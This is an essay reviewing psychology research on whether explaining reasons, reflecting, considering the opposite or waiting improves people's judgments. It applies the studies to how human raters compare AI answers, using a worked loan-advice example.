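In this invented example, answer A scores 9 on fit and 4 on presentation, while answer B scores 5 and 9. Suppose the user starts with a weight of .7 on fit and .3 on presentation, which reflects what will matter to her in the long run. A wins by 7.5 to 6.2. Then she has to write down her reasons, and it is easier to say that B has headings and a friendly tone than to say why A settles a worry that has bothered her for months. If this lowers her weight on fit to .4, B wins by 7.4 to 6.0, even though her scores for each quality have not changed.

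| Weight on fit | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 8.5 | 5.4 | A |
| .7 | 7.5 | 6.2 | A |
| .6 | 7.0 | 6.6 | A |
| .5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
| .4 | 6.0 | 7.4 | B |
| .2 | 5.0 | 8.2 | B |

A's lead over B is $9w - 5$, so the ranking flips when the weight on fit falls below 5/9, or about .56. If the user's weight drops only from .7 to .6, she still picks A in a pairwise comparison, but separate scores would show that A's lead had shrunk from 1.3 points to 0.4.

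Now suppose she starts with a weight of .4 on fit, because she skimmed both answers and B looked impressive. Writing down reasons might remind her that she came for advice about a loan. If that raises the weight to .7, she switches from B to A, and this time a change of the same size improves her judgment. So whether giving reasons helps or harms her judgment depends on how good her first weighting was and which way the reasons push it. Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, likewise accept that people can make good decisions from quick, unanalysed responses, but warn that irrelevant or false information can contaminate intuition without people knowing.

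Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, directly tested whether thinking about reasons changes how much weight people give to different features. In one experiment, participants rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces that differed in six features, such as whether the nose was straight or crooked. In another, participants rated 60 photographs from a college yearbook. Half of the participants first thought about why they liked each face. The researchers used regression to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. Thinking about reasons made the weights more variable and less consistent.

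Inconsistent weights affect judgments differently from a steady push towards presentation. Suppose that giving reasons raises the user's weight on fit by .2 half of the time and lowers it by .2 the other half. If she starts at .7, she ends up at .9 or .5, so she picks A half of the time instead of always. If she starts at .4, she ends up at .6 or .2, so she picks A half of the time instead of never. Random changes move both judgments towards chance, which hurts a rater who judged well at first and helps one who judged badly. This may partly explain why reasons looked so harmful in the jam and poster studies. People who gave no reasons did quite well by the researchers' standards, which left a lot of room for reasons to make judgments worse.

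The effect of these errors also depends on the rating format. If a large group of raters starts at a weight of .7 and their weights then vary by .2 in either direction, the errors cancel out in their average scores, which are still 7.5 for A and 6.2 for B, but their votes in a pairwise comparison split evenly. If reasons instead push everyone from .7 to .4, adding more raters won't correct the error in either the averages or the votes.

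### Who can give good reasons?

If giving reasons distorts a judgment because people name poor criteria, people who know the subject well should be less affected. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that explaining an attitude disrupted it mainly in people who knew little about the subject. Someone who follows politics has probably considered the arguments about a candidate many times, so her reasons will tend to agree with how she already feels. A voter who simply likes the candidate's manner may feel she has to give a policy as her reason.

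People can know something well without being able to describe it. The user with the loan knows better than anyone how much her debt bothers her, but she may have no better words for it than "I'd feel happier". A software engineer who rates a chatbot's code has both the knowledge and a vocabulary for bugs and style. Asking for reasons is therefore probably less risky for the engineer than for the user judging whether advice suits her, although these experiments didn't involve AI answers.

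A survey could also avoid poor reasons by asking the user to notice how she feels about each answer, without asking her to explain it. Wilson and Dunn (1986) compared people who analysed their reasons with people who concentrated on their feelings. Analysing reasons weakened the match between people's stated attitudes and their behaviour, but concentrating on feelings did not. Noticing her feelings might therefore protect the user's judgment about which advice suits her, but it wouldn't help her find the mistake about interest.

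### What if there is a correct answer?

None of Wilson's three experiments had a correct answer, so predictions of sports results are a useful further test. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in one round of the American college championship, using the eight games of 1995 and the eight of 1996. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to prediction contests, one group listed three reasons for each prediction, while the other followed its gut feelings and avoided long analysis. The group that gave reasons was right 65.2% of the time and the other group 70.4%, a statistically significant difference. Picking the betting market's favourites would have been right 78.1% of the time.

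The gap between the two groups was about one extra mistake in every 19 predictions. The comparison group was told to avoid analysis, so we can't tell from the experiment how either group would have done without instructions. With only 16 games, different results in a couple of them could have changed the gap noticeably.

Langbehn (2023) tried to repeat the finding in five experiments, reported in the master's thesis *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*. None gave evidence that gut feelings made forecasts more accurate, and people who followed them were no more confident. A thesis has usually had less scrutiny than a journal article, but five failed replications are stronger evidence than one small effect. Langbehn suggests that gut feeling may help only with subjective judgments and people's satisfaction with their own decisions.

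The basketball research also suggests that knowledge doesn't always protect people. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes work by Tina Kiesler and colleagues in which the most knowledgeable people were the worst at picking winners. They relied too much on specific facts about the teams and too little on the teams' past results. Kelly (2015) argues in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* that detail can do similar harm. In the weighting example, this would mean giving more weight to a vivid fact about a player and less to a dull but useful number.

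The kind of question may matter more than how much people know. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) asked one group to predict how much other people would like advertisements, and another group to estimate facts such as the length of a river. Giving reasons made the predictions worse and the estimates better. McMackin and Slovic argue that the advertisements called for intuition and the facts for analysis. This explanation fits the results well, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and two tasks are too few to show that this is the difference that matters.

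If they are right, asking the loan user for reasons could affect her two judgments in opposite ways. It might lead her to check the interest sums, which she can do step by step, but make her less sure whether the tone and priorities of the advice suit her. This is an inference, and it fails if she writes only about headings and friendliness. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) raised a similar doubt in *Thinking Too Much or Too Little?*, suggesting that people who are busy explaining themselves may think less about the options in front of them.

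### Describing, explaining and thinking aloud

Putting something into words can affect memory as well as preference. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who didn't. The researchers called this effect *verbal overshadowing*.

In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report*, a joint study whose methods the researchers fix in advance. They found that the effect is real but depends heavily on timing. When participants waited 20 minutes, described the robber and then saw the line-up, as in the original experiment, describing him reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. When they described him straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the reduction was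 about 4 points.

Verbal overshadowing is weak evidence that asking raters for reasons would harm their ratings of AI answers. A witness has to remember a robber's face, which is hard to describe, whereas an AI answer is already in words and usually stays on the screen. The effect is more relevant to ratings of images or voices, or when a rater has to recall how a long conversation felt.

Talking while thinking is not harmful in itself. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined the results of 94 studies in which people reported their thoughts while working on a task. People who simply said whatever passed through their minds were about as accurate as people who worked in silence, although they took longer. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better on average.

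The improvement is consistent with the jam study because most of the tasks were problems with correct answers, where having to explain a step can expose a mistake in it. In both cases, being asked to explain adds something to a person's thinking, which can help her solve a puzzle but mislead her when she judges a jam.

This suggests that a developer who wants to know what raters pay attention to could ask them to think aloud as they read, without asking why they prefer one answer. The user with the loan might say "four sentences, fine" and then "that's nice of it" when she reaches B's compliment. The developer would learn that she had noticed the compliment without her having to present it as a reason.

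## When does deliberation make judgments better?

More thought often improves judgments when there is a correct answer. For example, explaining their thinking helps people solve puzzles. But much of the benefit disappears when researchers compare people told to think hard with people given no such instruction. What people think about seems to matter more than how long they think. Looking for evidence against their own answer helps them more than trying to be fair or giving a reason for that answer. A similar approach may work for preferences, since people who see that their choices break a principle they accept often change those choices.

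### Answering the same question twice

Comparing quick thinkers with slow ones can mislead because the slow thinkers may know more. The two-response method avoids this problem by having each person answer the same question twice. People must first answer quickly while holding something else in memory, which leaves them little chance to think. They then see the question again and give a final answer, with no time limit and nothing to remember.

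*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) used this method to test two opposing predictions about political news. The first is that people reason to defend their own side, so a Democrat who thinks longer about a headline that flatters Democrats should become more likely to believe it, even if it is false. The second is that thinking exposes mistakes, so it should reduce belief in false headlines whichever party they favour.

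In the main experiment, 1,012 online participants each judged whether 16 headlines from social media, half of them false, accurately described something that had happened. Roughly 600 participants judged each headline twice. They had seven seconds to give their first answer, while remembering a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. The rest judged each headline once, with no time limit.

The researchers used a logistic regression, which measures changes in the log-odds of a "yes" answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that a participant calls a headline accurate. On the usual reading of such a model, the log-odds for false headlines fell by 0.38 between the first answer and the last. The change for true headlines was 0.36 higher, or −0.02, which is almost no change. Someone who at first believed 30% of the false headlines would believe about 23% of them after thinking,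 and would believe the true ones about as often as before.

Thinking did not make people more partisan. They were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their party, but this bias was about the same in their quick answers as in their final ones (a difference of 0.004, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.17). But the participants were not nationally representative, and few believed the false headlines to begin with, so the results may not apply to the people most easily fooled by false news.

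A pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines gave a similar result. However, people who gave a quick answer and then reconsidered it were still worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people who answered only once. In the main experiment, this was also true for headlines that went against the participant's politics, but not for headlines that supported them. A survey that collects a snap rating and then asks the rater to reconsider may therefore get a worse considered judgment than one that asks only once.

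Bago and De Neys (2017) also used the two-response method on logic problems and found that people often gave the correct answer straight away, despite a tempting wrong one. In a later experiment with statistical problems, participants got 50.7% right at first and 59.1% right after reflecting. If few participants abandoned a correct answer, about six in seven of the final correct answers had been correct from the start.

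The proportion depends on the problem. In a pilot for that experiment, 88 people answered a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Eight people answered correctly at first and 28 did after reflection, so at least 20 of the 28 had corrected themselves.

### Does telling people to slow down help?

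The main experiment shows that people judge worse when they can't think properly, but it doesn't show that asking them to think harder improves on what they would do anyway. People who rate AI answers don't normally have a seven-second limit or a pattern of dots to remember, so the relevant comparison is between a prompt to reflect and no prompt.

The experiment with statistical problems included this comparison. Most of the roughly 1,700 participants answered each of 12 problems only once, with different instructions for different groups. The problems had tempting wrong answers. In one, participants read about Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice, and ranked how likely various statements about her were. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

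| Instruction | Average share of problems correct |
|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 52.2% |
| No special instruction about speed or reflection | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 61.6% |

Rushing people lowered their accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while telling them to reflect raised it by only 2.7. The increase was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = .049) and not significant in others, including those that controlled for participants' prior knowledge of the relevant rules. A cash bonus for a correct answer raised accuracy by about two points.

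Knowledge made a much bigger difference. At least a day earlier, participants had answered two easy questions on each statistical rule, such as whether a car is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. In the group with no special instruction, people who had got both easy questions on a rule right solved 68.5% of the harder problems that needed it, compared with 26.5% for those who had got both wrong. Part of this gap probably reflects general ability, since people who understood other rules also did better. But people who don't know a rule may not discover it however long they reflect.

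Large rewards seem to have the same limit. When Enke and colleagues (2020) offered people in Nairobi the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers, participants spent much longer on the problems, but their accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. On the sixth, a set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. These puzzles need only simple arithmetic, which most people already knew and just had to apply.

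Training can supply the missing knowledge. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and found that even brief training improved their reasoning about everyday problems. Telling the user with the loan to reflect should help if she knows to compare a year's interest on the loan with a year's interest on the savings. If she doesn't, she may just spend longer being impressed by answer B's headings, and a sentence explaining the comparison would help her more than a prompt to reflect.

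### Looking for evidence against one's own answer

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies, one that seemed to show it deters crime and one that seemed to show it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) then tried to correct this kind of bias. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, both in this experiment and in a second one, in which people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

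Asking people to consider the opposite may work better than asking them to be fair because it gives them a specific question to answer. A biased reader may think she is already being fair, so a request for fairness gives her nothing new to do. This explanation is more likely than participants simply trying to please the researchers, since the request to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted but worked less well.

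Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether it matters which side people's reasons support. They asked 200 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For each, the volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct.

A person is well calibrated if she is right 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure, and so on for every level of confidence. Most people are overconfident. When they say 90%, they are typically right about 75% of the time. The researchers measured calibration by averaging the squared gaps:

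$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - h_k)^2$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers that people gave with confidence $p_k$, $h_k$ is the share of those that were correct, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Perfect calibration gives a score of 0. Someone who is always 90% sure and right 75% of the time scores $0.15^2$, or 0.0225.

All participants answered 30 questions in the normal way. On another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The kind of reason they wrote depended on their group.

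| What people wrote | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|
| One reason supporting their answer | None |
| One reason against their answer | Significant improvement |
| One reason of each kind | Slight improvement, not statistically significant |

Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing supporting reasons had no effect because people already think of them without a prompt. Opposing reasons were harder to produce. Of the 66 people who had to write them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers excluded these 11 from the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

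The most puzzling result is that writing one reason of each kind didn't improve calibration, because it should have if opposing reasons help and supporting reasons do nothing. But the opposing reasons in this group often did little more than qualify the supporting ones. The researchers then had 44 people write a reason for each answer before choosing, and calibration still didn't improve. So a form with one box for "pros" and one for "cons" may not be enough to make a rater take the cons seriously.

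Searching thoroughly for reasons improved calibration more than writing a single opposing reason did. In another experiment, 68 people wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers, spending about three minutes on each question, and rated how strong each reason was. Their calibration improved, but they still based their confidence mostly on the evidence for the answer they chose. Confidence correlated at .56 with the total strength of the reasons for that answer, and hardly at all with the total strength of the reasons against it. Writing opposing reasons seems to have made people less sure in general, without making them weigh those reasons properly on each question.

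These prompts mainly made people's confidence more accurate. Asking for a single opposing reason increased the number of correct answers only slightly. A simple pairwise comparison of AI answers would not record a change in confidence, because a user who goes from 90% sure that B is better to 60% sure still votes for B.

Considering the opposite can also help people who know a subject well. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even a bad one, an effect called anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less swayed by such a number if they first listed arguments against it. They explain that the number brings to mind facts that fit it, and that arguing against it brings up facts that don't. A good first impression of an AI answer could work in a similar way, but this is only an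 analogy, since an impression isn't a number.

The technique doesn't always work. In a study of how well lawyers predict the results of their own cases, some lawyers wrote down reasons why they might not achieve their goals, but their calibration did not improve. This may be because much of what decides a case is unknown to the lawyer. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists considering the alternative among the successful ways to reduce overconfidence, but focuses on how people deal with information they know they lack. The loan user could likewise write an excellent argument for keeping her savings and still not know whether her car will break down.

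### Expecting to justify a judgment

People may also check their own thinking for flaws if they expect someone else to check it. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under rather specific conditions.

Deliberation works best when people learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their judgment than about which judgment they reached.

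When these conditions don't hold, accountability can make judgments worse. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed to a judgment tend to defend it. Thinking harder can also lead people to use irrelevant information they would otherwise ignore.

If the user with the loan votes for answer B and the site then asks her to justify her vote, she will probably look for points in B's favour. If the site had told her before she read the answers that a financial adviser would ask how she had compared them, she would have had a good reason to check the interest. The students in the jam study had no critical reader to prepare for.

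### When choices break a principle people accept

Preferences usually have no correct answer, but people can still make choices that break a principle they believe in. Economists have studied whether people regard such choices as mistakes.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, and six principles for choosing between lotteries. One principle is that someone who prefers one of three options should still prefer it when one of the other two is removed. A participant breaks this principle if she picks a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switches to the $6 lottery once the $7 lottery is gone. The $7 lottery is clearly worse than the $10 one, so removing it gives her no reason to switch. Having the $7 lottery there may just have made the $10 lottery look good.

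The experiment had three stages, and participants could win real money on their decisions at every stage. They first saw each principle as a diagram with coloured circles, and decided whether to let it determine a choice or to make that choice themselves. Next, they chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the principles when choosing between them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a principle they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, give up the principle, do both, or change nothing.

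Participants accepted the principles about 85% of the time, but accepting a principle did not make them any better at following it. They broke the principles they had accepted 30% of the time and those they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Response to a conflict | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the principle | 47% |
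| Gave up the principle and kept their choices | 13% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% |
| Made some other combination of changes | About 3% |

When people's choices conflicted with a principle they held, they were more than three times as likely to change the choices as to give up the principle. In more than a third of cases, though, they changed neither, so survey designers can't assume that people want to resolve every inconsistency in their answers.

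*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers showed the students which of their choices conflicted with principles of rational choice and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted all but one of the principles better.

### Could the experimenter's framing explain the changes?

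A student who sees her choices next to a neat principle might guess that the researcher wants her to follow it. To guard against this, Nielsen and Rehbeck described each conflict neutrally, by saying that the rule would have chosen something different, and made it as easy to give up the principle as to change the choices. They also offered participants the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Participants accepted these absurd rules only about 11% of the time, and those who did were much more likely to give them up later. People were therefore not simply agreeing with whatever rule they were shown.

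However, this doesn't rule out a subtler kind of pressure. Participants can easily recognize the absurd rules, and may follow the sensible ones because they think an intelligent person should. In a shorter online version of the experiment, people who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices to match the principle. Perhaps they had made more careless mistakes, or were more willing to defer to a rule that looked authoritative.

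*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field, arguing that the main ways of testing whether people regard their choices as mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching". Older evidence suggests that people can resist such teaching. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people written arguments for and against one of the principles, and most of those who had broken it continued to do so. The results may differ partly because Slovic and Tversky's participants read a case for each side, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's saw an explanation of how their choices broke the rule.

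Some of the changes could also be due to chance. Nearly half of the participants who accepted the principle that they should always make the same choice between the same two lotteries broke it at least once. People who choose this erratically will sometimes become consistent just by choosing again. To distinguish chance from reconsideration, researchers need a comparison group that faces the same choices again without seeing the principle.

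Researchers are also testing how general the original result is. The 47% is an average over all six principles, and Varaine has worked on a replication that looks for differences between them. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment on whether people's willingness to revise depends on how clearly the researchers show the relationship between the lotteries' outcomes.

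Even if people revise their choices freely, consistency is a limited standard of quality. The participant who switched between the $10 and $6 lotteries could become consistent by choosing either one both times, and the principle doesn't determine which would suit her better. To find out whether her revised choice was better for her, researchers would have to ask her later how satisfied she was, as Wilson and colleagues did with the posters.

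### How these prompts differ from listing reasons

The difference between facts and taste can't fully explain when deliberation helps. Most of the successes involved facts, while jams and posters are matters of taste. But giving a supporting reason didn't improve calibration on trivia questions, and giving reasons didn't improve forecasts of basketball games, even though both tasks had correct answers.

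The effect of a prompt probably also depends on where it directs people's attention. An open request for reasons lets people write whatever is easiest to say, whereas the successful prompts directed them to something they would otherwise have neglected, such as evidence against their answer or a conflict between two of their choices. People also needed enough knowledge to recognise a mistake when they looked for one.

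Another difference is that participants in the experiments on inconsistent choices only had to look at what they had already chosen and decide whether they still wanted it, whereas those in the poster study had to explain their tastes in words.

No single experiment has varied all of these features, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes. But they suggest different prompts for the loan user's two questions. To help her judge whether answer B is correct, a site could ask her to find the claim in it most likely to be wrong, and tell her how to check the interest. To help her judge whether B suits her, it could show her that she chose the shorter answer in her last five comparisons and the longer one this time, and ask whether she wants to change anything. She might reply that she wants more detail when her savings are at stake, and keep her vote.

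## Does waiting before judging help?

There is little evidence that waiting helps by itself. In two experiments, people chose better after an hour's wait when they already knew what they would have to decide, but a large test did not support the popular claim that people choose best after a few minutes of distraction. Waiting does take less effort than following the prompts that worked best, which gave people something specific to look for. The user with the loan only has to read answers A and B today and vote tomorrow. However, people also change their ratings of AI answers within days without any prompt to reflect, so a vote that changes after a delay may have nothing to do with reflection.

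### What can change while a rater waits

A delay could affect the user's vote in at least four ways. She may think more and realise that the loan costs her more than the savings earn. Her pleasure at answer B's compliment may fade. She may forget details, such as the claim about interest she meant to check. Or she may judge by a different criterion, such as whether she would follow the advice.

Waiting brings more thought, less emotion and some forgetting, and each could easily improve or worsen her judgment. She might spend the evening thinking of excuses for keeping her savings, or forget B's impressive headings and remember only what it recommended. An experiment that compares immediate votes with delayed ones measures the sum of these effects.

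The timing of the delay also matters. The women in the poster study chose before their 25 days began, so their later regret doesn't show what effect waiting before the choice would have had.

### The claim that distraction beats thinking

In 2004 and 2006, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues published experiments suggesting that people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about them. They argued that the unconscious mind can handle far more information than conscious thought and keeps working on a problem while a person does something else. They called this the unconscious thought advantage, and news organisations turned it into advice to sleep on big decisions.

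In a typical experiment, people read about four cars, each described by 12 good or bad points. The best car has nine good points, two have six, and the worst has three. The points appear one at a time, so nobody can go back and compare. Some people then think about the cars for a few minutes, while others do puzzles, knowing they will have to give their opinion afterwards. Finally, everyone picks the car they think is best.

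In the best-known experiment, about 60% of the distracted people picked the best of four cars, compared with about 25% of those who had thought about it. Guessing would also be right 25% of the time, so the people who thought seemed to do no better than chance. Other experiments by supporters of the theory gave similar results. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2015) pooled six of them and found that 62% of the distracted people and 31% of the others had chosen correctly.

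Even if these results were right, they would be weak evidence on whether to wait. Both groups wait before choosing, so the experiment compares thinking with distraction, not a delayed choice with an immediate one. The experiment also defines the "best" car as the one with the most good points, so someone who prefers a car with six good points because one of them is safety counts as wrong.

Other researchers who tried to repeat the finding succeeded about half the time. In 2011, Strick and colleagues, who supported the theory, combined many published and unpublished results and found an average advantage for distraction of .218 standard deviations (95% confidence interval .130 to .307). With an effect this large, if half of the people who think about the cars choose the best one, roughly 59% of distracted people will. The size of the effect varied with details of the experiment, such as the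 complexity of the choice and the kind of puzzle people did. Strick and colleagues concluded that the effect was real but appeared only under the right conditions.

Critics suspected the result was luck. Each person in these experiments usually made only one choice, and the groups were small, so the groups could differ greatly if one happened to include a few more attentive people.

### A test with 399 students

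Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested both explanations by running a much larger experiment under the conditions Strick and colleagues found most favourable. Their participants were 399 first-year psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had run his early studies. Each student chose a car and an apartment, one after thinking and the other after three minutes of word-search puzzles. Half had to think for exactly three minutes, and the other half could think for as long as they liked.

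| What students did before choosing | Share who chose the best option |
|---|---|
| Word-search puzzles for three minutes | 61.9% |
| Thought for three minutes | 59.4% |
| Thought for as long as they liked | 56.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their results were almost eight times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had the large effect its supporters had reported. A rough calculation that treats each student's two choices as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 percentage points in favour of thinking to about 10 in favour of distraction. That range includes a small benefit from distraction but excludes a gap of 35 points.

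They also collected 61 published results from similar experiments. Of these, 45 were not significant, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured thinking. The 12 that favoured distraction all came from smaller, less precise experiments. Few small experiments had equally large effects in the opposite direction, as one would expect if some had gone unpublished. The average effect was .15 standard deviations before the researchers corrected for this imbalance and .02 afterwards (95% confidence interval −.10 to .14). The correction involves guessing at missing results, so the large experiment is better evidence.

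The comparison between fixed and free thinking time is more relevant to adding a delay to a survey. Students who could choose how long to think took 23 seconds on average. Those who had to wait three minutes said they had needed about 37 seconds, and the extra time did not make their choices significantly better. In both groups, students who took longer were no more likely to be right.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people made up their minds while reading about the options. Those who then did puzzles could remember their opinion, and those who thought about the choice may have looked only for points that supported it. They also had little else to examine, because only the names and pictures stayed on the screen. A user comparing AI answers can reread them if the site keeps them visible. If the site hides them for three minutes, she will probably keep the opinion she already has.

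### Fifteen seconds to apply a rule

Much shorter delays can accompany large changes in judgment. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues asked 359 online participants to judge whether people in short stories had broken a rule. In one story, Mary bans shoes inside her house to keep it clean. A guest who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a guest with filthy bare feet does the reverse.

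Some participants had to answer within four seconds. Others could not submit an answer until 15 seconds had passed.

| What the person in the story did | Said the rule was broken, four-second limit | Said the rule was broken, 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Broke only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Broke only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Broke both | 94% | 96% |
| Broke neither | 7% | 6% |

The delayed group relied more on the wording and less on the purpose. When the wording and purpose agreed, the two groups gave almost the same answers, so the hurried participants were not just answering at random. In a later experiment with 1,204 people, Flanagan and colleagues again found that the delayed group relied more on the wording.

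However, participants in the delayed group also saw the story again next to the question and had to explain their answers briefly in writing. The wording of a rule is easy to quote in an explanation, so the request for reasons may have caused some or all of the shift. The other group was also under unusual time pressure. The experiment therefore can't show whether 15 extra seconds would change the judgment of someone free to answer at her own pace.

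It is also unclear whether the shift was an improvement. Flanagan and colleagues begin with an Irish court case about a law that required a year's "continuous residence" before applying for citizenship. The High Court held that this ruled out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal called that reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. Both courts had plenty of time to reflect, but they disagreed about how much the wording should count.

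Paid raters face a similar choice when they apply written guidelines. Suppose a guideline tells them to mark down any answer over 300 words, because the developer wants to discourage padding. A rater who answers quickly might overlook the limit when the extra length is useful, while one who has to wait and explain her rating might enforce it. This is only a possibility, because nobody in these experiments rated AI answers. If it happened, ratings would become more uniform but not necessarily better.

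A developer couldn't reliably test such a delay by using AI models as the raters. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave models similar stories and told them either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for 15. The models produced a single number either way, so the instruction to reflect gave them no extra time to think. Two of the first four models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, gave much the same answers under both instructions. The other two, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, shifted their answers as people did when someone had broken only a rule's wording, but not when someone had broken only its purpose.

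### An hour to think about a choice

*Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) provides the best evidence for waiting because it separates thinking about a choice from the passage of time. The study paid 122 online workers $20 each to count the zeros in tables of digits, which took about a minute per table. Workers divided the job between two one-hour periods. They could finish by doing 40 tables in the first period, but usually had to do more in total if they put some off. At the steepest rate, workers who left everything to the second period had to do 60. The session lasted equally long whatever they chose, and they could spend any leftover time as they liked.

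| When workers learned the options and chose | Average number of tables put in the first period (out of 40) |
|---|---|
| Learned the options and chose straight away | 30.4 |
| Learned the options, waited an hour, then chose | 35.4 |
| Waited an hour, then learned the options and chose | 29.1 |
| Learned the options and chose an hour before work began | 31.6 |

Workers who knew the options during the wait put about five more tables in the first period than those who chose immediately (p = .02). The share of choices that put all the work first rose from 46% to 73%. Workers who spent the same hour without knowing the options did not differ significantly from those who chose immediately. Choosing in advance also had little effect, which suggests that the waiting group did not simply make a sensible plan at the start and stick to it.

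The online workers could have asked someone for advice during the hour, so Imas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and communication. Those who waited put 33.8 tables in the first period on average, compared with 29.6 for those who chose immediately (p = .012). Waiting didn't make people more reflective in general. Both groups also answered three puzzles they had not seen in advance, similar to the one about the bat and ball, and got about two right on average.

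Imas and colleagues conclude that people use the wait to imagine the consequences of each option. This is an inference, since they didn't record what anyone was thinking, but it explains why only people who knew the options benefited from waiting. It is also unusually clear which choice is better in this study, because most people would prefer to count fewer zeros for the same money, although someone might reasonably accept extra work for a free hour now.

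In a third experiment, 258 customers of a grocery shop in the Democratic Republic of Congo received a coupon for flour that gained value each day. When customers could use it immediately, 25% took the smallest amount on the first possible day. When they had to wait a day first, 9% did. But customers who could use the coupon immediately could save a trip by doing so, while those who had to wait needed to come back whatever they decided. Some may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. The effect of thinking about the choice may therefore be smaller than the difference between the groups.

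The loan user's choice between A and B partly resembles these tasks because she is also weighing money now against money later. If the site tells her today that she will vote tomorrow, she can imagine living with the loan and living with an empty savings account. But Imas and colleagues gave people accurate numbers. Answer B contains a false one, so thinking about B's consequences overnight could make her more confident in a mistake.

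None of these experiments shows whether a delay helps by letting emotion fade. Imas and colleagues cite research by Luca and colleagues (2017), who found that waiting periods for buying guns reduced gun homicides by as much as 17%. Buyers' anger may well fade during the wait, but they also don't have the gun yet, so the drop in deaths doesn't prove that their judgments changed. Dai and Fishbach (2013) found that people chose more patiently when they learned about a decision a month ahead, but a month also gives people time to pick up new information. A rater who waits that long may change her vote because she has talked to a financial adviser.

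### How many ratings change anyway?

To tell whether a delay or a prompt to reflect has changed people's ratings, we need to know how often the ratings would have changed without it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a first estimate for AI answers. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the 75 comparisons. The paper reports no instruction to reflect in between.

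The researchers used a language model to select pairs whose answers differed substantially. When testing their models, they left out the "slightly better" choices, which they considered too inconsistent.

Simple arithmetic shows how little randomness it takes to produce these figures. Suppose a person has a stable preference between two answers, and each judgment independently matches it with probability $p$. Her two judgments agree if both match her preference or if neither does:

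$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

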